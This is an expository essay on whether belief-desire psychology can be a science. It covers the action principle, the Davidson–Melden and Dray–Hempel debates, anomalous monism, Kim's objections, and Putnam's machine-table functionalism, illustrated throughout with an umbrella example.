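# Belief-Desire Psychology as a Science of Mind: Functionalism, Its Critics and Artificial Agents

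## What is belief-desire psychology, and what would make it a science?

Belief-desire psychology explains what people do by what they believe and what they want. For example, Ana takes an umbrella when she leaves the house because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Nobody needs training to give or follow such an explanation. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes that lawyers, teachers and therapists depend on the same pattern. Historians also depend on it when they ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to end slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy.

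Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such an explanation achieves. It may identify events in Ana's head that caused her to reach for the umbrella, or it may only show that taking the umbrella made sense, given how she saw things. Even if beliefs and desires do cause actions, talk about them might be like a farmer's weather lore, which is useful for planning a day but isn't a basis for a science.

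### Attitudes, contents and the action principle

Ana's belief and her desire are both propositional attitudes, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. Its content is what it is about, which the "that" clause expresses in a report such as "Ana believes that it will rain." People can have different attitudes with the same content, as when Ana believes that it will rain, a gardener wants it to rain, and a couple planning an outdoor wedding fear that it will.

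Splitting a mental state into attitude and content lets one generalisation cover every subject a person might think about, where otherwise each subject would need its own rule. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) draws a comparison with physics. The phrase "has a mass of *n* kilograms" has a gap for a number, and the phrase "believes that *p*" has a gap for a proposition. Physicists can state one law for all bodies because arithmetic relates the numbers. For example, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Logic relates propositions in a similar way, and everyday generalisations about the mind rely on those relations. Someone who fears that *p* wants it to be the case that not-*p*. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction.

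The most important generalisation here connects attitudes to behaviour. In Churchland's version, someone who desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and can bring *q* about will do so, "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". For Ana, *p* is that she stays dry and *q* is that she takes an umbrella.

Ana can meet Churchland's conditions on desire, belief and ability and still leave her umbrella behind. On a cloudless morning she wants to stay dry, has an umbrella within reach, and believes that if she takes it she will stay dry, since she will stay dry whatever she does. The principle then holds only because of its escape clause, which applies because she prefers the strategy of going without. It is neater to strengthen the condition on belief. The action principle then becomes: other things equal, someone who wants *p*, believes that doing *q* will bring about *p*,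 and can do *q*, does *q*. On a dry day Ana doesn't believe that taking the umbrella will keep her dry. On a wet day she does, because she believes that it will rain and that umbrellas keep rain off. The everyday explanation leaves out the second belief because everybody knows what umbrellas do.

The principle still needs its escape clause. Ana may leave her umbrella at home because she needs both hands for a pushchair, which is a conflicting desire, or because she has a good raincoat, which is a preferred strategy. Philosophers call a generalisation that holds only when other things are equal a ceteris paribus law. Here the exceptions mostly consist of further beliefs and desires, so we can describe them in the principle's own terms. But nobody can list them all, or state in general how much Ana must want her hands free before she leaves the umbrella at home. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993),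 in *What is Folk Psychology?*, offer a similarly loose generalisation: a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will "typically" order one. The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as a fire alarm, a fainting fit or a lost wallet.

### The practice, the theory behind it, and the sciences that borrow its words

Philosophers usually call this "folk psychology," but the term is ambiguous. Writers use it both for something people do and for a theory that might explain how they do it.

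Ana's neighbour Ben sees her pick up the umbrella. Stich and Ravenscroft list five abilities that a person like Ben has. He can describe Ana as believing that it will rain, explain her behaviour by that belief, and predict that she will put the umbrella up when the first drops fall. He can also anticipate what she will do without putting anything into words, as an umpire does when he backs away from a furious baseball manager, or as a cat does when it anticipates which way a mouse will run. And if someone reads him a generalisation like the one about the beer, he will agree with it. People also describe animals and machines this way, saying that the dog wants a bone or that the chess program is thinking about its next move, and it is not always clear how much of this is metaphor.

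Philosophers disagree about how Ben makes this prediction. According to theory-theory, his brain contains a theory of human behaviour, most of it inaccessible to him, much as a speaker's brain may contain a grammar that the speaker cannot state. According to the rival view, simulation theory, he imagines having Ana's beliefs and desires and lets his own decision-making run on them. If he would then fetch an umbrella, he predicts that she will. Psychologists call the practice "theory of mind", a name that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out, assumes that theory-theory is right.

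The choice matters because an inner theory could be false, and then beliefs and desires might turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If Ben simulates, he has no inner theory that could be false. But he would still agree with generalisations about belief and desire when he heard them, and Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that these generalisations could be badly wrong however he makes his predictions.

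They therefore separate an internal sense of "folk psychology", the mechanism in Ben's head, from an external sense, the set of commonplaces he would accept or a simple theory that entails them. Neither is straightforward to refute. Several equally simple theories might entail the same commonplaces, in which case there would be no single folk psychology to refute. The mechanism might consist entirely of instructions, like a recipe, which can produce bad results but cannot be false because it makes no claims.

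Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, goes further and calls what people learn to do a craft rather than a theory. He calls the theory of folk psychology "the ideology about the craft". Generations of cooks have wrongly believed that searing meat seals in the juices, but this didn't make their steaks worse. Ben may likewise be very good at predicting Ana while being quite wrong about what goes on inside her. So the success of the practice is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

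The practice may also involve beliefs and desires less often than it seems to. The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses John, who predicts that a driver, Betty, will stop at a red light. He could reason that she believes stopping is safest, that she wants to be safe, and that people, other things equal, act to get what they want in light of what they believe. Or he could just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects the second, and thinks his colleagues have exaggerated how much mind-reading people do. Similarly, Ben may know only that people carry umbrellas under dark skies.

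To tell the two apart, one needs a case where the person's belief is false. If Ana has read the forecast for the wrong city, she will carry her umbrella under a blue sky, and a rule based on the sky will wrongly predict that she leaves it at home. Developmental psychologists use such cases to study children. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024) describes the standard task, in which children see Jill put a toy in a drawer, see the toy moved to a cupboard while she is away, and are asked where she will look for it. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy is. Older children say the drawer, and the change typically comes in the preschool years. The older children's answer is what one would expect if they were thinking about Jill's belief, but they would also give it if they were following the rule that people look where they last put things.

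Wellman studies the everyday practice, asking how children come to explain people by belief and desire. Other scientists use the vocabulary in their own theories. The social psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their beliefs and intentions, the norms they perceive around them, and how much control they think they have. Some researchers think that scientific work of this kind is still folk psychology. Derek Penn has complained that most of his colleagues who study whether animals understand minds are doing "comparative folk psychology", since they take their terms from everyday talk and never specify them as computations or neural processes.

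In *When does ‘Folk Psychology’ Count as Folk Psychological?*, Hochstein replies that a word's origin does little to settle whether its use is scientific. "Time" and "space" are also everyday words, and physicists changed the inferences that people draw with them. Psychologists have begun to do the same with "belief". For example, someone using Ajzen's model takes account of norms and circumstances that people ordinarily ignore when they explain one another's behavior. On Hochstein's criterion, a use of "belief" is scientific if theory and experiment inform it, even if neuroscientists never find anything in the brain that corresponds to belief.

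He is right about the word, but his criterion is deliberately easy to meet. He allows that a scientific theory can be false, as Newtonian mechanics is, without becoming a folk theory, so a psychology of belief could fully meet his criterion even if beliefs did not exist. To be a *serious* science, one with a claim to describe how minds work, belief-desire psychology needs more than good method.

### Four tests

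The first test is whether belief-desire explanations identify causes. If Ana took her umbrella because she believed that it would rain, that belief made a difference to what she did. Had she read a forecast of dry weather and lost the belief, with everything else about her unchanged, she would have left the umbrella behind. An explanation can make an action look sensible and still fail this test if something else caused the action.

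To be a science, belief-desire psychology must also make generalisations that can fail. Suppose that Ana walks out into the rain without her umbrella. Ben can always say afterwards that she must not have minded getting wet, and the escape clause in the action principle makes it tempting to do so. But if he may say that every time, nothing Ana does will ever count against the principle. To make a prediction that could turn out false, an investigator needs evidence about her beliefs and desires that does not come from the action in question, such as what she says beforehand that she expects, or what she would bet on rain.

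Third, a science improves as its practitioners find errors, revise the theory, and explain things they could not explain before. Whether belief-desire psychology passes this test depends heavily on which version one considers. Churchland holds that everyday psychology has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks. That may be true of Ben, but it doesn't settle whether Ajzen and his successors have made progress.

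The last test is whether belief-desire psychology fits with other sciences. Its accounts of belief and desire should at least not contradict the findings of neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and preferably should connect with them. People disagree about how close the connection has to be. Chemistry fits with physics, although chemists rarely derive a reaction from quantum mechanics. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of, so they don't expect each kind of belief to correspond to a single kind of brain state.

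In 1981 Churchland judged everyday psychology by how much it leaves unexplained, how it has developed over its history, and how well it coheres with neighbouring sciences. The tests of improvement and fit cover these criteria. He did not argue at length about causes or the possibility of failure, because he thought it obvious that folk psychology is an empirical theory with causal laws. Many of his opponents deny this, so the list also needs the tests of causes and possible failure.

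A theory can predict successfully even if the things it describes don't exist. Navigators can still fix a ship's position by treating the stars as points on a great sphere that turns around the Earth once a day, although there is no such sphere. Successful prediction counts in favour of a theory, sometimes heavily, but to find out whether Ana's belief is real, we have to ask what explains the success.

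### Four answers

One answer is that belief-desire psychology is a developing science. On this view, whose best-known defender is Jerry Fodor, Ana has inner states with the contents that Ben attributes to her, those states cause her to take the umbrella, and psychologists can discover the laws they obey. A second answer is that it describes rational action. Ben makes sense of Ana by fitting her to a standard of what a reasonable person would think and do, and such a standard is not one of the laws of nature. A third, Churchland's, is that it is a false theory that a completed neuroscience will replace, and that strictly speaking Ana has no beliefs or desires. A fourth is that it is a tool for predicting what Ana will do, and it can be useful to Ben for that purpose without naming anything inside her.

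Philosophers often associate that last answer with Dennett, though his own position is harder to classify. *True Believers* contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. For a realist, asking whether Ana believes it will rain is like asking whether she has a particular virus. There is a fact about what is inside her, and an observer such as Ben makes an educated guess at it. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has talent or style. People can be right or wrong about that too, but nobody would expect to settle it by examining what is inside her.

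## Do beliefs and desires cause actions, or only show why they were reasonable?

Suppose Ben says that Ana took her umbrella because she believed it would rain. Through the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers argued over whether such explanations identify the cause of an action or only show that it was sensible. If they only show that it was sensible, belief-desire psychology fails the test of identifying causes, since calling an action sensible doesn't identify its cause any more than calling a chess move sound does.

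### Dray's norm and Hempel's law

William Dray (1957), in *Laws and Explanation in History*, attacked the "covering law" model, on which we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the circumstances. Historians, he thought, explain a decision by showing that it was the thing to do, and they need no law for that. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets his pattern of explanation beside that of Carl Hempel, the covering law model's leading defender. Filled in for Ana, Dray's pattern is:

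1. Ana was going out, wanted to stay dry, and believed that it would rain.
2. In that situation, the thing to do is to take an umbrella.
3. Therefore, Ana took an umbrella.

Hempel objected that line 2 expresses a norm, and a norm cannot explain what Ana did in fact do. Suppose that she had rushed out without her umbrella. She would still have wanted to stay dry and believed that it would rain, and taking an umbrella would still have been the thing to do. Premises that hold whether she takes the umbrella or leaves it cannot tell us why she took it. Hempel's own version is:

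1. Ana was going out, wanted to stay dry, and believed that it would rain.
2. Ana was a rational agent at the time.
3. Any rational agent in that situation will probably take an umbrella.
4. Therefore, Ana took an umbrella.

Patten notes in *Carl Hempel* that an empirical law now replaces Dray's evaluative principle. If Ana rushes out without her umbrella, either she was not being rational or this was one of the exceptions that "probably" allows for.

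Hempel is right about Dray's pattern, but his own line 3 is less clearly an empirical law. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, asks what "rational" means in that line. If it names a character trait that only some people have, line 3 doesn't cover everyone who acts for reasons. A man who stays in bed on Friday the 13th to avoid bad luck may lack the trait, but we still explain his behaviour by giving his reason. If "rational" instead means that a person acts on this particular desire and belief at this particular moment, line 3 applies to everybody, but it is close to the tautology that people who act on a desire and a belief act on them.

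Davidson thinks the generalisation we rely on is about Ana alone. Wanting to stay dry is partly a disposition to do what one thinks will keep one dry. So when Ben tells us what Ana wants, we learn how she would act in many other situations, but almost nothing about other people. Hempel himself, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), had classed explanation by reasons as "broadly dispositional". Davidson compares such an explanation with saying that a sugar cube dissolved in coffee because it was soluble. This is not advanced science, but it has content because it implies that something about the cube caused it to dissolve.

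### The logical-connection argument

Neither pattern contains the word "cause", and in the early 1960s many philosophers thought it did not belong there. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling.

A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* that a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect". A spark is distinct from an explosion in this way, because we can describe the spark completely without mentioning the explosion, and we need experience to learn that sparks set off gas. But it is hard to say what wanting to take an umbrella is without mentioning taking one. If someone had an umbrella within reach and no reason not to take it, but didn't take it, we would doubt that they had wanted to. The want and the action seem to be connected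 by meaning, and Melden concluded that they could not be cause and effect. Philosophers call this the logical-connection argument.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a reason can cause an action even if the two are logically connected. Causation holds between events, however they are described, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions. If A caused B, then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Similarly, calling an injury a burn says something about what caused it, but burns still have causes.

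He also doubted that the connection was as tight as Melden's argument required. If "soluble" just means "dissolves when placed in water", one test settles whether something is soluble, but no single test settles whether someone wants something. Ana's wish to stay dry shows in how she feels about wet socks and how often she checks the forecast, as well as in what she does with her umbrella. So her wanting to stay dry does not entail that she took the umbrella, and we learn something when Ben tells us that she took it for that reason.

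### Having a reason and acting on it

On Melden's account, reasons explain an action by showing us how to describe it. Suppose a driver raises his arm, and we learn that he was coming up to a turn, knew that he ought to signal, and knew how. In that setting raising his arm *is* signalling, and we understand it once we describe it that way.

Davidson agrees that we understand the action better under its new description. But we cannot tell from the setting why the driver raised his arm. He might have been waving to a friend on the pavement. He would still have had a reason to signal, and his arm would have gone up at the right moment, but he would not have raised it for that reason.

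Ana wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. She is also on her way to see her sister, who lent her the umbrella and wants it back. Either consideration makes it reasonable to take the umbrella, but suppose she takes it only to return it to her sister. Dray's pattern fits both reasons equally well, so it doesn't show which one she acted on. According to Davidson, she acted on her wish to return the umbrella because that wish, and not her wish to stay dry, caused her to take it.

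Davidson's argument for this is that nobody has offered another account of the word "because" in "she took it because her sister wanted it back". He does not claim that this is a proof. An account without causes could rely on what Ana says, but she could be wrong. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive they acted on. Asking what Ana would have done if her sister had not wanted the umbrella is a much better test, but it is also how one would ordinarily look for a cause. So Davidson's challenge to find another account still looks strong, and it persuaded most philosophers of action.

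Some of the remaining disagreement is about what a reason is, which Hans-Johann Glock sees as the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers. Davidson holds that a reason is a state of believing or wanting. On the rival view, a reason is *what* someone believes or wants, so Ana's reason is the coming rain and nothing in her mind. This is a natural way to talk about reasons, but actions still need a mental cause. If Ana has read the forecast for the wrong city and no rain is coming, she still picks up the umbrella because she believes it will rain.

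### The climber who lets go

A belief and a desire can cause an action and make it reasonable without being the agent's reasons for it. Davidson himself gave the best-known example in a 1973 paper. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused this and made it reasonable, but he did not choose to let go or do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

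Sometimes the causal chain departs from the plan outside the agent. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that in an intentional action events must unfold roughly as the agent planned. This condition excludes the pig case, because the stampede was not part of the plan. It does not exclude the case of the climber, where the chain goes wrong before his hands move. Adding that his belief and desire must first produce a further want, the want to loosen his hold, does not help either, because this want could also unnerve him.

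Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the agent's reasons for it. They must cause it "in the right way", perhaps through a process of reasoning that meets standards of rationality. But specifying which processes qualify would require saying what counts as good evidence and how a person should weigh conflicting desires. So although Dray was wrong to leave out causes, the causal account still needs something like his norm.

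The climber example shows that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it an intentional action, but reasons may still be causes. This may be less of a problem for psychologists than for Davidson, who was looking for a definition of intentional action in terms of belief, desire and cause. A scientist who could follow the process in the climber's head might be able to tell trembling from deciding without such a definition, as doctors can tell a twitch from a wave.

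### Causes without strict laws

If beliefs and desires cause actions, it seems there should be laws linking them to actions. Paul Churchland proposed one in 1970, an early version of the action principle, which applied to anyone with no "overriding" want. Davidson complained that we often find out which want was overriding only by seeing what the person does. Besides, even with no competing want, Ana might want to stay dry and believe that an umbrella would keep her dry, but fail to put the two together as she hurries out. A physicist can tell in advance whether a body is falling in a vacuum, and what allowance to make if it isn't, but Ben has no comparable way to check whether something will stop Ana from acting on her belief and desire, or to allow for it.

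In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson argued that no amount of work would turn such generalisations into strict laws. He began from three premises:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. When Ana notices the clouds, her noticing helps cause her hand to move.
2. Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them both.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

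Together they look inconsistent. If Ana's noticing caused her hand to move, a strict law covers the noticing, so there seems to be a strict law about a mental event after all.

Davidson again answers by separating events from their descriptions. Suppose a hurricane causes a catastrophe, Tuesday's *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5. A strict law may cover these two events, but it will describe them in the terms of physics. In the same way, a strict law can cover Ana's noticing without describing it as noticing.

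These premises imply that Ana's noticing was a physical event. It caused her hand to move, so some strict law covers both events. By the third premise, that law does not describe the noticing in mental terms. Davidson takes physics to be the only theory complete enough to supply such a law, so the noticing must have a physical description, and any event with a physical description is a physical event. Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that has physical causes or effects is itself a physical event, and anomalous because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict law. The identity is between individual events. Ana's noticing on Monday is one event in her brain and her noticing on Tuesday is another, and the two need not be of the same physical kind.

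Davidson says that he assumes the first two premises of the argument. Someone who doubts that every causal relation must fall under a strict law therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion. He argues for the third premise, but adds that nothing he can say about it "deserves to be called a proof".

### Why rationality is supposed to rule out the laws

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of rough generalisation. Some can be made more precise in the same vocabulary, as when physicists look for further physical conditions to explain the exceptions to a physical regularity. Others can be made more precise only in different terms. "Windows tend to break when something hits them hard enough" gives us reason to believe that a precise law is at work, but that law would not be about windows. Davidson thinks that all generalisations linking the mental and the physical are of this second kind.

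His argument begins with measurement. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Suppose someone seemed to find three rods that broke this rule. We would probably say that the rods were not rigid. We could hardly conclude that length works differently for them, since we would no longer know what we meant by their lengths. The rule is part of what makes it possible to assign lengths.

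In Davidson's view, rationality plays this part for beliefs and desires. If someone seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, all at once, we wonder whether we have identified his preferences correctly. We also cannot assign beliefs one at a time. Suppose we try to define, without using mental terms, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. We might say that he utters the sound "Yes" on hearing the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, answers intentionally, and means to be truthful. However many conditions we add, we always need a further one that is mental.

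Suppose a neuroscientist claims to have found a strict law that whenever a person's brain is in state B, that person believes it will rain. One morning Ana's brain is in state B, but she hangs out the washing, leaves her umbrella at home, bets a friend ten pounds that the day will stay dry, and seems sincere when she says it will. We would conclude that the law had failed, not that she believed it would rain, because our evidence for her beliefs has to fit together into a roughly sensible whole. A physicist can determine what state a neuron is in without asking whether it would be reasonable for the neuron to be in that state.

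This is a good reason to expect exceptions to any such law, but a weaker reason to think that no such law could be true. Davidson grants that some physical description, perhaps a hopelessly long one, might happen to fit all and only the people who believe that it will rain. He claims that we could never have grounds to treat the match as a strict law.

### Kim's objection

Suppose that Ana's umbrella, a birthday present, falls off a shelf and breaks a vase. The vase broke because of the umbrella's weight and the height of the shelf, and the fact that the umbrella was a present was irrelevant. Jaegwon Kim charged that on Davidson's view, an event's mental properties are just as irrelevant to what it causes. Ana's noticing the clouds causes her hand to move, but the strict law behind this involves only physical properties, so the fact that the event was a noticing of clouds seems to make no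 difference to the effect. In 1989 Kim argued that if anomalous monism were true, one could shuffle mental properties among the world's events at random, or remove them altogether, without changing any causal relation.

Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that events cause other events, and that it makes no sense to add that they do so "by virtue of" some of their properties. This is hard to accept, since we can ask and answer the question about the vase. Davidson and Kim also mean different things by "event". In a passage that Davidson quotes in "Mental Events", Kim ties the identity of an event to the identity of the property involved, so for him every cause already includes a property. For Davidson an event is a dated particular, and we bring in properties only when we describe it.

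Davidson's other reply is better. Since 1970 he had held that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones, meaning that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. So Kim's shuffle could not leave the physical world unchanged. Removing Ana's belief that it will rain would require changing something in her brain, and that change might well stop her from reaching for the umbrella.

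Kim answered with a dilemma about how strong this dependence is. If it means only that no two events in the actual world differ mentally while matching physically, we can't infer from it what Ana would have done without her belief. If it also covers how things might have been, it looks like a set of laws connecting the physical with the mental, which Davidson was supposed to have ruled out. Davidson can reply that he ruled out only strict laws. A rough generalisation can support the claim that Ana would have left her umbrella behind if she had expected a dry day, and that is all Ben needs to cite her belief as a cause. This reply may not satisfy someone who thinks that only strict laws confer causal power, but by that standard a hammer's hardness would have no causal power either.

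### Is logic any more normative than arithmetic?

Churchland thinks the appeal to norms is mistaken from the start. His rule that people conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" relies on logic, just as the classical gas law relies on arithmetic to relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and nobody infers from the gas law that gases obey a norm of good arithmetic. Churchland argues that logical relations are just as objective as arithmetical ones, and that norms come in only because we happen to value most of the patterns that everyday psychology describes. Some of its laws describe patterns that no one would call ideals. One of Churchland's examples is that someone who wants a thing with all his heart and learns that he will not get it is shattered, unless he has unusual strength of character.

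This refutes the argument that psychological laws are norms because they mention logical relations. Davidson's argument is different. He starts from how we find out what people believe, and he could accept everything Churchland says about the form of the laws. If a gas departs from the gas law at very high pressure, we don't doubt that it has a temperature. But if Ana departed from the rule about *p* and *q* on every subject, so that she drew no conclusions from anything, we would begin to doubt that she had beliefs. Scientists can also improve the gas law in its own terms, as Johannes van der Waals did in 1873 when he added corrections for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them. It is not obvious what the corresponding corrections would be for the psychological law's qualification "barring confusion, distraction".

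Churchland's second objection is stronger. He says everyday psychology ascribes to people only a minimal and truncated rationality. Davidson requires a "large degree" of consistency but never says how large. If a little is enough, psychologists can discover how people actually reason, including where they regularly reason badly, without having to conclude that their subjects have no beliefs.

The lack of strict laws is also less of a handicap for psychology than it sounds. Davidson supposed that most science, like everyday lore, consists of generalisations that could be made precise only in another vocabulary. His example is the weather, where no strict law covers cool, cloudy days with rain in the afternoon. In this respect psychology is no worse off than meteorology, although psychologists, unlike meteorologists, have to consider what would be reasonable when they attribute beliefs and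 desires to someone.

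## How did Putnam propose to turn mental states into something science could study?

On Davidson's view, Ana's noticing the clouds on Monday may differ physically from her noticing them on Tuesday. A science of mind needs to explain what makes both of them noticings of clouds, because its generalisations cover kinds of state, such as believing that it will rain, rather than single events in one person's head. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that states of the same mental kind share a causal role. They relate in the same way to a creature's sensory inputs, its behaviour and its other states, whatever the creature is made of. Putnam arrived at this view, called functionalism, by comparing people with computing machines.

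### From an analogy to a theory

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and prints symbols on a tape. A finite table of instructions determines what it does next, given its current state and the symbol it is reading. An engineer can describe such a machine by its parts, and a logician can describe it by the table alone. In *Minds and machines* (1960), Putnam suggested that mental states are to brain states as the states in the table are to the physical states of the hardware. Puzzles like those about mind and body therefore also arise for the machine. Nobody thinks the machine's puzzles call for a deep theory, so Putnam concluded that ours are "wholly linguistic and logical in character".

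*Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004) traces how Putnam's views changed, and points out that in 1960 he thought a psychology modelled on a machine table had already failed, so he was not yet proposing a science. His reason was empirical. A Turing machine's next state depends only on its present state and input, but human mental states "do not form a causally closed system" to the same extent. For example, a fever can change what Ana thinks without her having perceived or inferred anything.

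Jerry Fodor, a former student of Putnam's, was more hopeful. In 1965 he argued that psychologists first describe the functions that a system's parts perform and later find the mechanisms that perform them. For example, an engine needs something to lift its valves, which is a camshaft in some engines and a different part in others. Piccinini thinks that Fodor may have persuaded Putnam that a psychology of functional states was possible. In 1967 Putnam stated the resulting view in terms of machine tables, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975).

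### A machine with two states

To explain machine tables, Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, uses a machine that sells soft drinks. Suppose that a drink costs ten cents and the machine takes five-cent and ten-cent coins. Its table is:

| Coin | In State 1 | In State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five cents | Give nothing; go to State 2 | Give a drink; go to State 1 |
| Ten cents | Give a drink; stay in State 1 | Give a drink and five cents; go to State 1 |

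If a customer puts in five cents and then ten, the first coin produces nothing and takes the machine to State 2. The second produces a drink and five cents in change, and returns the machine to State 1. If the ten-cent coin had gone in first, it would have produced a drink and no change. The effect of a coin therefore depends on both its value and the machine's state.

The table also defines State 1 completely. It is the state in which five cents produces nothing and moves the machine to State 2, while ten cents produces a drink and leaves the machine in State 1. State 2 is defined in the same way, with reference to State 1. Neither definition mentions gears or circuits, and Block notes that the machine's parts could even be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. He suggests reading each state as a desire for a certain amount of money, as a crude picture of functionalism, although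 no functionalist thinks that a drinks machine desires anything.

Putnam's theory uses probabilistic automata, in which the same input in the same state can have different results, each with a fixed probability. Suppose the coin slot is worn, and one five-cent coin in ten drops through without registering. In State 1 a five-cent coin now leads to State 2 with probability 0.9, and in State 2 it produces a drink with probability 0.9. If the machine starts in State 1, a customer who inserts two five-cent coins gets a drink with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that only one coin registers and the machine ends in State 2 is 0.18, and the probability that neither registers is 0.01.

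Putnam then defines a Description of a system as a true statement that it has certain distinct states, which are related to one another and to its inputs and outputs by the probabilities in a certain machine table. That table is the system's Functional Organization, and the state the system is in at a given time is its Total State. Someone who knows that the worn machine's Total State is State 2 can predict what the next coin will probably do, without knowing anything about the wiring. Functional Organization and Total State are both relative to a Description, because one system can have several Descriptions. For example, the drinks machine might also have a table for its cooling system, with temperatures as inputs and a compressor that is on or off.

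### Pain, preference and learning

Putnam used pain as his example. Some philosophers thought it made no sense to say that pain is a brain state, since a person can know that she is in pain without knowing anything about brains. Putnam replied that people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and yet temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. What pain is, he thought, is an empirical question, and his hypothesis about it has four parts:

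1. All organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Every organism that can feel pain has at least one Description of a certain kind. In other words, to be capable of feeling pain is to have the right kind of Functional Organization.
3. No organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. Each Description of that kind picks out certain sensory inputs as the painful ones. An organism that fits the Description is in pain whenever it receives at least one of these inputs, and never otherwise.

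Putnam included the third part so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. For the fourth, he had in mind inputs from pain sensors, organs that normally signal damage to the body or dangerous heat and pressure. He admitted that "a certain kind" is vague, but thought the claim that pain is a brain state was even vaguer. He saw making his own claim precise as the work of psychology.

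Belief and desire enter Putnam's account when he specifies the kind of organisation he means. It must include something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes, and something like an inductive logic, which lets the machine learn from experience. Inputs from the pain sensors must rank very low in the machine's preferences.

Suppose an automaton organised like Ana must decide whether to take an umbrella. It scores a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. If the probability of rain is *p*, taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it behind scores an average of 10 × (1 − *p*), so taking it is better whenever *p* is above 0.2. If rain has often followed dark clouds, the inductive logic might raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 when dark clouds appear, and the automaton will then take the umbrella. The scores play the role of desires, and the probability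 plays the role of a belief.

A machine like this would also make the escape clause in the action principle more precise. The clause doesn't specify how much Ana must want her hands free for a pushchair before she leaves the umbrella at home. In the automaton, the pushchair might lower the score for carrying an umbrella from 8 to 3. It would then take the umbrella only if *p* were above 0.7, so at 0.6 it would leave the umbrella behind. Nobody has such a table for Ana, but Putnam's proposal at least gives psychologists a way to state what the everyday principle leaves open.

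Functionalism also differs from logical behaviourism, the view that a mental state is a set of dispositions to behave. Putnam imagined two animals whose motor nerves had been cut, so that both were paralysed and disposed to do nothing. If only one still had working sensory nerves, only that one could feel pain. A behaviourist cannot tell the two apart, but a functionalist can, because an injury would change the internal state of only one of them.

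### The octopus

The main rival to Putnam's hypothesis was the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam said its defenders would have to find one such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Any animals on other planets that feel pain would have to be in it too. Putnam thought it far more likely that physically different systems can be in the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

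Putnam allowed that all animals in pain might share a physical state. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately from different kinds of cells, and evolution might likewise produce the same brain state wherever there is pain. But the brain-state theory requires a shared physical state for *every* psychological state, so he argued that it "has collapsed" if even one, such as hunger, is a different physical state in octopuses and mammals. He dismissed as ad hoc the reply that hunger is being in either the octopus state or the mammal state.

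This is a prediction about what neuroscientists will find, and Putnam had no measurements of octopus brains to support it. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, added some evidence from humans. In right-handed people, early injury can lead the right hemisphere to take over language functions. Cases like this matter more than octopuses for a theory of belief, because a neighbour whose brain reorganised itself in childhood may share thousands of Ana's beliefs, while an octopus presumably shares very few.

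Jaegwon Kim made the good objection in 1972 that two nervous systems can differ under one scheme of classification and be in the same physical state under another. In Putnam's own example of the eye, the octopus belongs with the mammals if eyes are sorted by overall structure, but not if they are sorted by the cells they came from. "Hungry" is also a coarse category. A hungry octopus and a hungry person find food very differently, and if we ignore these differences when we call both hungry, we should perhaps ignore as many differences between their brains. Block replies that the brain-state theorist must say what the common physical state is. This is fair, but Putnam had not identified the common functional state either.

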